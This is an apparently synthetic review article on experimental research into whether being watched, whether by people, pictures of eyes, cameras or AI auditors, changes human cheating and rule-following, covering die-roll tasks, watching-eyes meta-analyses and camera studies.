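# Whether AI monitors and companions change human honesty and rule-following

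## How experiments measure honesty, and why being watched might matter

Psychologists and economists study whether people cheat less, follow rules more closely or reveal different things about themselves when someone is watching or will read what they report. Cheating here means gaining by a false report or by breaking a stated rule. The first studies used human observers. Researchers have since turned to robots, chatbots and automated auditors, because software now does some of the listening, checking and grading that clerks, inspectors and teachers used to do.

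Suppose an employee rode the bus on a work trip but claims 40 dollars for a taxi. She could make the claim to a clerk across a desk or type it into a web form that perhaps nobody will read. She could also tell it to a chatbot, which thanks her and fills in the same form, or submit it to a program that compares each claim with card payments and sends mismatches to her manager. The lie and the 40 dollars are the same in all four cases, but the cases differ in who or what receives the claim, what they might think of her, and how likely she is to get caught. Most of the evidence on those differences comes from simpler laboratory tasks, in which people report a number and are paid based on it.

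### The die-roll task

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008; journal version 2013) introduced the task that most later experiments borrow. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private and were asked to type in the first number they rolled. Reporting a number from 1 to 5 earned them that many Swiss francs, and reporting a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and told the students to roll again as often as they liked to check that the die was fair, so the number left face up didn't reveal the first roll.

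Nobody could show that any particular student had lied, but widespread lying would be visible in the group's results. With a fair die, a large honest group would report each of the six payoffs about 16.7% of the time. Of the 389 first-time participants, 35.0% reported the five-franc roll, 27.2% the four-franc roll and only 6.4% the roll that paid nothing.

Getting from those percentages to a share of liars takes a little algebra. Let *s* be the share of the group that reports the top-paying number, and *p* the share of people who claim it among those who did not roll it. One sixth of the group really rolled it and says so. The other five sixths did not, and a fraction *p* of them claims it anyway. So

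s = 1/6 + (5/6)p, which gives p = (s − 1/6) / (5/6).

With *s* at 35%, *p* is 0.183/0.833, or 22%. The share of people who reported the worthless roll can be used to estimate honesty. Nobody gains by falsely reporting that roll, so the 6.4% who reported it were presumably telling the truth. About one in six honest people would have rolled it, so the estimated share of honest people is six times 6.4%, or about 39%.

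Full cheating means overstating a result to get the highest payoff, and partial cheating means overstating it by less. The four-franc reports are evidence of partial cheating because they were ten percentage points more common than chance would predict, and anyone trying to earn the most money would have reported a higher-paying result.

The method's estimates are noisy. If 100 people all report honestly, the share reporting the top number has a standard error of √((1/6 × 5/6)/100), or about 3.7 percentage points. Roughly one such group in twenty will fall outside the range from 9% to 24%. If 24% report the top number, the formula estimates that 9% of the group lied, even though no one did. Comparing two groups takes larger samples, and an experimenter needs about 330 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in top reports from 35% to 25%.

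That matters for the first test of observation with this task, in which Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi gave some students an envelope of five coins and told them to take what their roll had earned. In one group, 140 students left the sealed envelope on their desks, where the experimenter could match it to them. In the other, 137 dropped it into a box by the door, so nobody could tell who had taken what. Students took all five coins from 29% of the traceable envelopes and 33% of the untraceable ones. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi read this as a sign that reputation has little effect on lying. But with groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference is about eleven points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

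### Checking a result

A replication repeats an earlier experiment with new participants to see whether the result is the same. In preregistration, researchers post their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they see the data, so they cannot pick the test with the most favorable result afterwards. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate, which will be biased if some kinds of results were more likely to be published than others.

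*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) is a cautionary case for honesty research. A 2012 paper had reported that people overstate less on a tax form if they sign the declaration of truth at the top instead of the bottom, and governments used the idea. The earlier paper's two laboratory experiments had 101 and 60 participants, around 30 in each condition. The effect on claimed performance was about one standard deviation, which is very large for such a small change to a form. Five of the original researchers then joined a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 1,235 people, which found no difference in how many people cheated, how much they overclaimed or what travel expenses they claimed.

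### How common cheating is

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies of the die-roll type, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is what a group would earn if everyone were honest and 1 is what it would earn if everyone cheated as much as possible, the average report was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of the possible gains from lying. In almost every experiment with six outcomes, participants reported the second-highest outcome more often than chance allows, so partial cheating is not limited to the Zurich students.

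Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, analyzed a broader set of 565 experiments and examined how many people lied as well as how much money they claimed. They estimated that 52% of people lie in die-roll tasks and about 30% in coin-flip tasks, where the only way to lie is to report the opposite result. In matrix tasks, where people report how many number puzzles they have solved, the estimate was 48%.

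Half of people can lie while three quarters of the money is left behind because the first figure counts liars and the second measures how much they take. Someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 4 counts as one liar but takes only part of the available gain. The 52% is an upper bound because it is calculated from people who rolled the worst number and so had the most to gain. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the literature, and students supplied 63% of their observations. Overall, the results suggest that many people lie a little, fewer lie as much as they can, and a large group does not lie at all.

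Some evidence suggests that the die-roll task captures conduct outside the laboratory. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* (Gross and De Dreu, 2020) lists earlier studies in which high die-roll reports were associated with riding public transport without paying, skipping work without a reason, keeping undeserved pay and watering down milk for sale.

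### What holds people back

In the standard economic model of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker in 1968, a person lies whenever the gain is larger than the expected punishment. The die-roll task has no punishment, so everyone should report the top number. Most people do not, and the model needs more terms. A simple version is that a person lies when

gain > self-image cost + social-image cost + (detection risk × penalty).

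Self-image cost is the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. Social-image cost is the discomfort of being thought dishonest by someone else. Detection risk is how likely a person thinks they are to be found out and penalised.

Invented numbers show how this works for the taxi claim. Suppose the employee would give up 15 dollars to avoid the loss of self-respect she feels wherever she lies, and another 20 to avoid lying to the clerk's face. She also expects a 5% chance of a 200-dollar penalty, which is an expected loss of 10 dollars. The total is 45 dollars, more than the 40 she would gain, so she tells the clerk the truth. The web form has no clerk, so the total drops to 25 and she lies. If the chatbot feels slightly like a person, it might restore 5 of the 20 dollars, which is not enough to stop her. The checking program doesn't feel like a person, but if it raises the chance of a penalty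 to 25%, the expected penalty alone is 50 dollars and she is honest again.

The evidence for these terms comes mainly from partial cheating. Modesty about money explains little, since 85% of students took the full five francs when Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi took away the die and let 34 of them choose a payment. A dislike of lying cannot by itself push reports of four francs above one in six. If every liar added two francs to the truth, liars who rolled a two-franc number would report four, but those who rolled a four would report five, so reports of four would gain no more than they lost. Something must make four attractive in itself, probably that it looks less suspicious than five. First-time participants asked to guess the results expected, on average, 28% of reports to be fives and 17% to be fours. *Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating* (Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, 2018)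 formally models this concern about suspicion, assuming that people suffer in proportion to the amount others would suspect them of taking.

Abeler and colleagues tested the suspicion idea directly. Their participants drew from an urn with two possible results, one better paid than the other. When the experimenters raised the true chance of the better result from 10% to 60%, which makes claiming it less suspicious, the share of people who lied upwards rose by almost 30 percentage points. The lie itself was the same, so a dislike of lying alone cannot explain the change. People also overstated less when the draw happened on a computer, where the experimenters could later see it. But if people cared only about looking honest, the theory often predicts that they would all give the same report, and they never do. Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen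 as honest.

Bašić and Quercia (2020), in *The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying*, tried to vary self-image and social-image concerns separately. Some participants saw live video of their own face while they reported a die roll. Others saw a live observer, who could read their report but not see the die. A control group watched a silent recording of a newsreader. Honest reports would average 3.5. The actual average was 4.70 in the control group, 4.62 among those who saw their own face, and 4.34 among those who saw the observer. The observer therefore reduced lying, even without being able to prove that anyone had lied. The effect is not large, and it weakens to p = 0.059 with control variables. The result for one's own face is weak evidence against an effect of self-image concerns, because the video made people only slightly more focused on themselves.

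Beliefs about other people should shift both image costs, because a lie seems less serious, both to the liar and to observers, when everyone tells it. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) separates beliefs about what others do from beliefs about what others approve of. Participants moved a circle across a screen while their money shrank, under a rule to wait at a red light. Across the baseline versions, 55–70% waited, although they were alone and anonymous and jumping the light hurt nobody. Gächter and colleagues trace most of this to unconditional respect for rules and to expectations about others.

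In lying tasks, the effect of beliefs about other people's behavior is harder to find. Abeler and colleagues shifted people's beliefs about how often others report the high result by more than 20 points, but people's own reports hardly changed. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) found in a preregistered dice game that a partner who visibly cheated did not make people cheat more. Rule-following and honesty are modestly related. Gross and De Dreu tested 65 students on both, about a week apart, and those who obeyed a costly and pointless rule gave somewhat lower die reports (a correlation of −0.29).

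The weak spot in this account is the formula's first term, gain. It implies that larger stakes should produce more lying, but Abeler and colleagues found almost no change as the possible gain rose from cents to 50 dollars. Perhaps a bigger lie also does more harm to self-respect and raises more suspicion, which would offset the larger gain. The formula is best treated as a way to sort explanations, since nobody has measured its terms in dollars.

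### Where an AI could enter

Concern for social image requires an observer whose opinion matters to the person. Social presence is the sense that another being with a mind is there, and when the other party is a machine, the main uncertainty is whether people feel it. A person may feel it strongly with a talking robot and not at all with a web form, regardless of what the robot or the form can actually perceive.

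Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, note that most research has studied machines as advisers and very little has studied machines that verify what people report. The difference matters because each role an AI can take affects different parts of the explanation of honesty.

| Role | What it does | Terms it could move |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Suggests watching, with no observer behind it, as a picture of eyes does | Self-image cost; social-image cost, if people react as though someone were there |
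| Onlooker | Is present while the person acts, but takes no report and makes none | Social-image cost, through social presence; detection risk, if people suspect a recording |
| Recipient | Takes the report without checking it | Social-image cost, which may fall when a machine replaces a human |
| Monitor | Watches conduct or checks reports, with possible consequences | Detection risk and penalty; social-image cost, if a human reads the findings |
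| Evaluator | Grades the person or their work | Gain, since a good impression now pays; beliefs about what the grader rewards |
| Assistant | Advises the person or acts for them | Self-image cost, if the person can share the blame; beliefs about what is acceptable |

Some of these effects work in opposite directions. Replacing a human auditor with software may make people think they are more likely to be caught, because they tend to see machines as consistent and hard to fool, but it may also make getting caught less shameful. Several experiments have found that people cheat more when a machine only takes their report, but we can't infer from this what happens when the machine also checks it.

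An experiment's design can also add a second role without anyone noticing. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a set of experiments on AI as an assistant, used a version of the die-roll task that shows the roll on a computer screen. That version tends to make reports more honest, presumably because people suspect that the computer keeps a record. In all these experiments, the participant's belief is what matters. A robot with no camera can raise the perceived risk of detection if people think it has one, and a checking program doesn't deter people who don't know about it.

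## Whether pictures of eyes make people behave better

A picture of eyes does not raise the real chance of getting caught. If people still behave better in front of one, merely feeling watched may be enough to change what they do. Psychologists call this improvement the watching-eyes effect and have tested it for two decades, mostly on generosity but also on littering, lying and paying for coffee. The question matters for AI because designers can easily put a face on a chatbot or a payment terminal. If pictures of eyes made people honest, such a face might do the same even if the machine checked nothing.

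### Eye spots and an honesty box

The claim began with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has to accept the decision. Keeping everything breaks no rule, so the game measures generosity rather than honesty. Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's watching?*, ran five versions of it. Some participants used a computer that displayed stylized eye spots, and some wore earmuffs that deadened the sounds of other people. Their choices were equally anonymous in every version. Almost twice as many people gave something with the eye spots as in the control groups, while the earmuffs made no significant difference. Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013), in *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, count 124 people in the study, a small sample, and put the rise in the average gift at 0.30 standard deviations.

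A year later, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, tested the idea in a coffee room at Newcastle University. The 48 members of the psychology division could pay for drinks through an honesty box, under a notice that listed tea at 30 pence, coffee at 50 and milk at 10. For ten weeks, the researchers alternated the banner on the notice weekly between a pair of eyes looking straight at the reader and a picture of flowers. Nobody using the room knew about the experiment, and anyone who didn't pay was unlikely to be seen. Each week the researchers divided the money collected by the amount of milk used, which roughly indicated how many drinks people had taken.

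For each litre of milk used, people paid 41.7 pence in the weeks with pictures of eyes, 2.76 times the 15.1 pence they paid in the weeks with flowers. Payments rose at every change from flowers to eyes and fell at every change back. Most drinks evidently still went unpaid in the weeks with eyes, because a litre of milk goes into many cups and 41.7 pence didn't cover two cups of tea.

Paying for coffee is closer to this report's subject than the dictator game, because the price list states a rule. But the result consists of ten weekly totals. Nobody recorded who paid, so the eyes could have led non-payers to pay or regular payers to pay more. One conscientious person's absences could also have affected the totals.

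### How a picture could change behavior

Bateson and colleagues proposed an automatic mechanism. The human brain contains cells that respond selectively to faces and eyes. A picture might activate them, give people an unconscious impression of being watched and so make them act as though their reputation were at stake. Some researchers call this the evolutionary legacy hypothesis. On this hypothesis, people evolved a response to signs of monitoring that an image can trigger by mistake (Saunders, Taylor and Atkinson, 2016, *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations*). Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, describe the proposed steps: eyes catch people's attention, people then think about themselves, and this makes them care more about how others would judge them.

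In the earlier formula, the picture would raise the social-image cost of cheating even though nobody is watching. Economists had been puzzled that people are generous in laboratory experiments even when they are anonymous. Bateson and colleagues suggested that faint cues of being watched in the laboratory might override the experimenter's assurance of anonymity. If the effect is that strong, pictures of eyes should change behavior in laboratory experiments as well as in coffee rooms.

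Evidence that pictures of eyes make people feel watched is mixed. Dear and colleagues cite an experiment in which people imagined walking down a busy corridor in an embarrassing T-shirt. Those whose answer page had eyes at the top thought more passers-by would notice. But when Nettle and colleagues hung posters of eyes around a laboratory, participants felt as anonymous as those who saw a university logo. The feeling of being watched may be unconscious, in which case a questionnaire would miss it. The only evidence for the mechanism would then be changes in behavior, which have been hard to replicate.

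### The failed replications

Carbon and Hesslinger (2011) were the first to examine the coffee-room study closely, in *Bateson et al.'s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*. They read the ten totals off the published chart and found that the original statistical test assumed equal variance, which the data did not have. Correcting for this raised the p-value from .011 to .054. That is a small change, and a simpler test based only on the ranking of the weeks still gave .016. Their stronger objection to the design is that the pictures alternated in a fixed order, so anything else that followed a two-week cycle could have produced the same pattern. They also asked 13 people to rate the original pictures, and found that takings rose as much with how frightening a picture was as with how much it seemed to watch the viewer.

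Carbon and Hesslinger then ran their own experiment, which some later writers count as a failed replication. They gave 138 students a questionnaire printed with either eyes or flowers. The students answered whether they would lend notes to a classmate, support a neighbor who had lost a job, want revenge on a bully or help a threatened teenager. They also reported how often they washed their hands and how free they thought their will was. The eyes had no effect on any answer. But the students handled no money and had no rule to break, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether eyes affect what people pay into honesty boxes.

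Manesi and Pollet (2017), in *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect*, tested people who didn't know they were in a study. In three experiments, they dropped a total of 540 apparently lost letters in 13 Dutch neighborhoods. The envelopes carried stylized eyes, flowers or, in two of the experiments, no picture. Finders were no more likely to return the letters with eyes than the others. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but the experiments could have missed a modest effect. Even if the letters had been split into just two groups and half had been returned, the return rates would have had to differ by about 12 percentage points to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

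In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) again used the dictator game, in a preregistered study of 355 students who each had ten Canadian dollars to divide. One group saw eye spots on the computer desktop just before deciding. Another saw a blank desktop. The remaining students knew that their choices would later appear on a whiteboard for everyone to see, beside their participant numbers. The eyes did not increase giving, and the students who saw them felt no more watched than those who didn't (2.39 against 2.74 on a seven-point scale).

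The whiteboard did make students feel more watched, with a score of 3.64, but it didn't increase giving either. This is probably because more than half of the students in the private groups already gave five dollars, an even split, and few people give more than that. Since even real publicity had no visible effect, it is hard to interpret the picture's failure to increase giving.

*“Watching Eyes” Do Not Strengthen the Behavioral Intention of Donating Blood* (Otsubo, Masuda and Yamaguchi, 2023) is the largest of these studies, a preregistered experiment with 1,408 Japanese adults. Participants read an essay on either the importance of giving blood or a neutral topic, then looked at eyes or a control image while saying how willing they were to donate. The eyes had no significant effect after either essay. However, stating an intention doesn't commit anyone to donating, and people may act quite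 differently from how they answer such a question.

*Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (Lv, Zhang et al., July 2026) reports two online studies with 260 and 256 participants. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Participants saw either the Eye of Horus, an ancient Egyptian symbol, or a cloud on the task page. The researchers ran 30 statistical tests and got one p-value below .05. One or two would be expected by chance if nothing had any effect.

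That single result went against the prediction, because 48 of the 64 proposers who saw the eye in the second study offered an exact half, compared with 57 of the 64 who saw the cloud. The difference (p = .040) was no longer significant after Lv and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They suggest that people online may treat an eye as decoration. The game also left little room for improvement, because the average offer was above half the money in every group.

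### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Four teams have pooled the evidence and reached different conclusions. Nettle and colleagues combined the seven available dictator-game studies, including a new one of their own. Stefanie Northover and three co-authors (2017) ran two larger analyses of dictator games and charity donations. Northover's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives the number of experiments and participants, and Fradera (2016), in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity*, gives the effect sizes. Dear and colleagues looked only at antisocial behavior. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, published two analyses in *Current Psychology* that pooled studies of good behavior, bad behavior and moral judgments.

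Most of the results are odds ratios. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the dictator games that Nettle and colleagues pooled, 79.4% of people gave something with eyes on display and 73.4% without. The odds of giving were 0.794/0.206, or 3.85, with eyes and 0.734/0.266, or 2.76, without. The odds ratio is 3.85/2.76, or about 1.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. For amounts, the meta-analyses use *d* or *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

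| Meta-analysis | Evidence pooled | Result | Share behaving well with eyes, if 50% do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettle and colleagues (2013) | 7 dictator-game studies, 887 people | Giving anything: odds ratio 1.39. Average gift: *d* = 0.04, not significant | 58% |
| Northover and colleagues (2017) | 26 experiments on the amount given (2,732 people) and 27 on giving anything (19,512 people) | Effects of .03 and .13, neither significant | 53% |
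| Dear and colleagues (2019) | 15 experiments on antisocial behavior, 2,035 people | Odds ratio for misbehaving 0.65 | 61% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 91 articles, 216 effects | Doing something or not: odds ratio 1.26. Amount: *g* = 0.117. Both significant | 56% |

The last column puts the results on one scale, assuming that Northover's .13 is the logarithm of an odds ratio, the usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes. On that scale, the estimates seem to conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. All four show better behavior, by three to eleven percentage points. The disagreement is partly over whether a small effect differs reliably from zero.

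Some of the remaining gap comes from measuring different outcomes. In the new experiment by Nettle and colleagues, 118 students each had five pounds to share. With pictures of eyes on the wall, 80% gave something, compared with 63% in the control group, but the average gift didn't change. Only 9% gave away more than half, compared with 22% in the control group. Nettle and colleagues concluded that eyes may push people toward ordinary behavior instead of making them more generous. Northover's larger analysis found no significant effect even on the share of people who gave something.

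Dear and colleagues give another reason to consider bad behavior and generosity separately. Being seen to misbehave nearly always harms a person's reputation, but extra generosity doesn't always improve it, so a fear of being watched should reduce bad behavior more reliably than it increases giving. Their result fits this idea, but Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on the type of behavior and found no significant difference.

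The reported 35% fall in antisocial behavior comes from an odds ratio of 0.65. The number of people who misbehave falls by about a third only if misbehavior is rare. If 40% of people would otherwise litter, an odds ratio of 0.65 lowers the share to 30%, a fall of one quarter.

More importantly, little of the 35% comes from studies of honesty. The evidence for a benefit comes mainly from studies of littering. Dear and colleagues label four of their 15 experiments as tests of dishonesty, one of which used a robot's eyes, and none of the four found a significant effect. Combining the four using the team's own fixed-effects formula gives an odds ratio of 0.89 for 492 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.35, so eyes might have reduced cheating by a fair amount or increased it.

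The choice of which studies to include also matters. Dear and colleagues left out the coffee-room study, the best-known experiment on the subject, because weekly takings don't show how many people paid. For the same reason, they left out a field experiment with newspaper honesty boxes, which they list among the studies that found no consistent effect. They excluded a study with coin tosses and die rolls because its results were too close to what honest reporting would produce to show how many people lied. They also criticize Northover's team for including two experiments that took place in the dark, where there was little reason to expect pictures of eyes to work.

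Some posters in the field studies had more than eyes on them. One, aimed at bicycle thieves, included the words "We're Watching You" and a police logo, so readers may have expected officers or cameras. Dear and colleagues ran their analysis with and without three studies that used such signs. With those studies included, a model that assumes the same true effect in every study gave a reduction of only 12%. A model that lets the effect vary, and so gives small studies more weight, still gave 35%.

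Publication bias could inflate all of these estimates if unfavorable results go unpublished. For example, Adam Sparks ran three early experiments for a master's thesis at McMaster University. People who saw eyes were no more generous than people who saw landscapes, and in one experiment they were significantly less generous. Dear and colleagues searched for unpublished work, and several of their tests found no sign of publication bias. One of those tests is hard to believe because it should shrink an inflated estimate, but it returned an effect about seven times larger than the uncorrected one. The team warns that this method works badly on a small and varied set of studies.

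Selective analysis is harder to detect. Northover lists studies in which pictures of eyes affected only men, only people who were not angry, or only behavior toward members of one's own group. Some researchers found an effect only when few people were around, and others only when many were. Any of these effects might be real, but researchers who check enough subgroups will usually find an apparent effect in at least one. Few of these findings have held up in a second study.

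### Nettle's defense of the coffee-room result

Daniel Nettle thinks that critics have lumped very different experiments together. His paper *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022) responds to two books that cite the coffee-room study as a finding that failed to replicate. As far as he knows, nobody has tried to repeat it. The study involved a real task, people who didn't know they were in an experiment, few real onlookers and a low rate of payment to begin with. Laboratory games usually have none of these features. Participants know that a researcher will examine their choices, so they already feel watched, and many are generous from the start.

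The failed replications support this argument. Students in Rotella's control group felt somewhat observed even without pictures of eyes, and most gave half. Lv's participants offered more than half on average. An effect that raises good behavior from 50% to 56% would raise it only from 90% to 92%, a change too small for most experiments to detect. Nettle also notes that Northover's analysis excluded the coffee-room study and similar field experiments by design, so it can't show that those studies' results were false.

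Several field experiments have found that people behave better near pictures of eyes. Nettle cites a Japanese tavern where collection boxes with eyes drew more donations. Dear and colleagues mention supermarket charity buckets that took 48% more with eyes on them. Francey and Bergmüller (2012), in *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good*, found that people spent about twice as long clearing up garbage near a picture of eyes. People in that study noticed the sign more often when it showed flowers, which counts against the common objection that eyes simply draw attention to a notice. Oda (2019), in *Is the Watching-Eye Effect a Fluke?*, notes that three studies of collection boxes found a stronger effect when fewer people were nearby.

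Nettle says he knows of no failed test under these field conditions, though he admits he hasn't followed the literature closely. At least some studies may count as failed tests. The people who found letters in Manesi and Pollet's study didn't know they were being studied, and the newspaper study used honesty boxes. Oda also lists an experiment on hand-washing by medical students that found no benefit, and one in which eyes reduced donations to a collection box. Nettle could answer that some of these people weren't alone, or that posting a stranger's letter takes more effort than dropping coins in a box, but each such exception would narrow his claim.

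One of his positive examples is also doubtful. The charity Keep Britain Tidy put up posters against dog fouling that showed eyes and a written warning that someone was watching. The charity reported a benefit based on a detailed analysis, but Dear and colleagues found none in the simple comparison with nearby areas.

The defense also weakens the theory. Bateson and colleagues had suggested that pictures of eyes act automatically, even on people who have just been told they are anonymous. If the pictures do nothing once people feel slightly observed, the automatic response is much weaker than they suggested. Haley and Fessler's original result also becomes hard to explain, since their participants knew they were in an experiment. Nettle accepts that the laboratory effects have not replicated reliably, but he still claims that pictures of eyes can help in quiet places where most people ignore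 a rule and nobody is really watching. Nobody has refuted this, but the direct evidence for it still consists of ten weekly totals from one coffee room.

### What a fair replication would need

Nettle can't repeat the experiment himself, because his department no longer has a kitchen with an honesty box and his colleagues know about the research. Someone else would need to find many honesty boxes in different buildings, with users who don't know about the study and are usually alone when they pay. They should first record payments for a few weeks and choose places where many drinks, but not nearly all, go unpaid. Nettle and colleagues point out that an experiment is most sensitive when about half of people comply when no eyes are displayed.

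Each room should get pictures of eyes and control pictures in random order, so that paydays or regular meetings don't coincide with only one kind. Flowers are a poor control because seeming to watch people isn't the only way eyes differ from them. Closed eyes would be better, and Oda describes a laboratory study that used them. The notice should have no warning or logo. A counter on the coffee machine and a record of each payment would show whether more people pay or the same people pay more. The experiment should run for months, because a poster that stops working after a week has little practical value. Oda cites evidence that eyes work only when people see them briefly.

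The sample size needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. If pictures of eyes really do nearly triple payments, a handful of rooms would be enough to show it. But if the effect is as small as the average in Wang's analysis, an experiment needs about 1,150 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if people in the same room copy each other. The researchers should preregister the main comparison and publish the result whatever it is.

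### Small studies of faces on screens

These numbers are a reason for caution in research on chatbots, kiosks and online forms with faces. Suppose a face on a screen has the same small effect of 0.117 standard deviations, and an experimenter compares 30 people who see the face with 30 who don't. The experiment would have only about a 7% chance of a significant result. The measured difference would have to be at least half a standard deviation to be significant, which is over four times the true effect. About one in nine of the significant results would have the wrong sign. A designer therefore can't use a striking result from such a study to judge how much a face helps.

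Die-roll experiments need far more people, because many people who report a high roll really got one. An average-sized effect would cut the Zurich students' estimated rate of false top reports from 22% to about 18%, which would lower top reports overall from 35% to 32%. Detecting that overall drop would take more than 3,500 people in each group.

Generosity in a dictator game is a poor predictor of whether people will submit an honest expense claim, and the few experiments on lying found no clear benefit from pictures of eyes. Most were also brief, and an improvement on the first day may not last, because someone who files expenses through the same program every week will get used to its face.

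Even a large and lasting effect could come from the perceived risk of being caught, if people take the face on a tablet or robot as a sign that the device is recording them. They might then cheat again once they learned that it keeps no record. To test whether the face itself has an effect, experimenters could ask participants whether they thought the device was recording them, and compare the face with a plain notice that says it is.

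## Human onlookers, cameras and robots in the room

Real observers change behavior more reliably than pictures of eyes do, although the average effect is modest. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) pooled 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. People did more to help others, such as giving money, donating blood or volunteering, when they could be seen (correlation 0.141, 95% confidence interval 0.106 to 0.175). The effect is about 0.28 standard deviations, more than twice what Wang and colleagues found for pictures of eyes. If 43% of people give something in private, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 57% in public.

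The effect was stronger when someone was there specifically to watch than when participants only had the impression of being watched. It was also stronger when they expected their choice to affect how others would treat them later in the experiment, when they played repeatedly, and when they played in groups instead of bargaining in pairs. This suggests that people care about their reputation with someone who can act on it. Laboratory studies also found larger effects than field and online studies, so the average may overstate the effect in ordinary life.

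Experiments on cheating, as opposed to generosity, are far smaller, and many compare groups of about 20 people.

### Classmates in the room

Pascual-Ezama, Dunfield and colleagues (2015), in *Peer Effects in Unethical Behavior*, varied supervision and whether peers were present. In their first experiment, 133 Spanish undergraduates solved pages of word-search puzzles. The first page paid 55 cents, each further page paid 5 cents less, and students could stop whenever they chose. The researchers also promised to announce in class which students were the most efficient. Some students worked alone, and others sat in a room with classmates they knew well.

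Under high supervision, students wrote their names on their notebooks and handed them to the researcher. Under low supervision, each student left an unnamed notebook on a pile and reported how many pages they had finished. This seemed anonymous, but the student's notebook had 12 pages and all the others in the pile had 11, so the researchers could identify it later.

Nobody overclaimed under high supervision. Under low supervision, the 20 students who worked alone claimed to have finished 8.75 pages on average but had finished only 4.55. The 26 who worked among classmates claimed 8.50 and had finished 6.27. Working among classmates cut the average overclaim roughly in half, from 4.20 pages to 2.23. All the students who worked alone overclaimed, while about a quarter of those with classmates were honest.

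Students alone spent 2.13 minutes per page they claimed. Those with classmates spent 3.44 minutes, the same as classmates under high supervision, even though they had finished fewer pages than they claimed. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues suspect that these students were pretending to work. If so, they changed their visible behavior but kept cheating, to a lesser extent, where others couldn't see.

How much company reduced overclaiming also depended on what the others seemed to be doing. In later experiments, the researchers planted students who finished suspiciously fast. Participants overclaimed by an average of 3.17 pages with one planted student in the room and 4.09 with three, which was almost the same as for students who worked alone. These groups had only 24 and 22 members, but the pattern makes sense because an onlooker who seems to be cheating too is unlikely to disapprove.

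### Cameras and seeing oneself

A camera can act as several kinds of onlooker, depending on what people believe about the recording. In *The Influence of the Presentation of Camera Surveillance on Cheating*, Jansen, Giebels and colleagues (2018) gave 86 Dutch students nine number puzzles and offered money for each correct answer. The experimenter asked them to stop after 10 minutes, put the answer sheet on another desk so they could mark their own work, and left the room for 15 minutes. A hidden camera recorded whether they kept working after time was up or corrected their answers from the sheet.

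Three of the four groups of students signed a form that explained a visible camera or monitor. The first group read that an independent party would check the recording for punishable behavior. The second read that researchers would use the recording to study nonverbal behavior. The third saw themselves on a monitor and read that a computer was tracking their eye movements without saving the video.

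| What students believed | Cheated | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No camera | 7 of 21 | 15% to 57% |
| An authority would watch | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
| Others would evaluate their behavior | 3 of 22 | 3% to 35% |
| They could see themselves on a monitor | 0 of 23 | 0% to 15% |

Groups this small can establish little, as the intervals calculated here from the counts show. Cheating was significantly less common with the authority (p = .009) and the monitor (p = .003) than with no camera. But if two of the 20 students in the authority group had cheated instead of none, the p-value for that group would have been about .13. The experiment also can't show that an authority deters cheating better than an ordinary observer, because the difference between 0 of 20 and 3 of 22 could easily be due to chance (p = .23).

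Jansen and colleagues attribute the result for the monitor to self-awareness, because people who see themselves compare their conduct with their own standards. Cheating would then do more damage to their self-image. However, the students in this group also believed that a computer was tracking their eyes, which might reveal that they were looking at the answer sheet. Bašić and Quercia showed people their own faces without telling them their eyes were being tracked, and found almost no change in die-roll reports.

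A study of five-year-olds in Japan comes closer to isolating the effect of the self-image. Onishi and Kanakogi (2026), in *Online Academic Cheating in Young Children and its Prevention*, tested 148 children in four groups of 37. Each child took a short test that included one very hard question, with the answer sheet about 60 centimeters to the left. An adult supervised either in the room or over a video call that showed only the child's face and chest. With the adult in the room, 8.1% of the children copied from the sheet, compared with 35.1% on the call.

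Before the test, 92% of the children on the call correctly said that the adult could not see where the sheet would lie, and 81% of those with an adult in the room correctly said that she could. The result held among the children who answered correctly. A human face was present in both settings, so its presence alone does not explain the difference in cheating. Children cheated more when the adult could see less, but she was also physically farther away.

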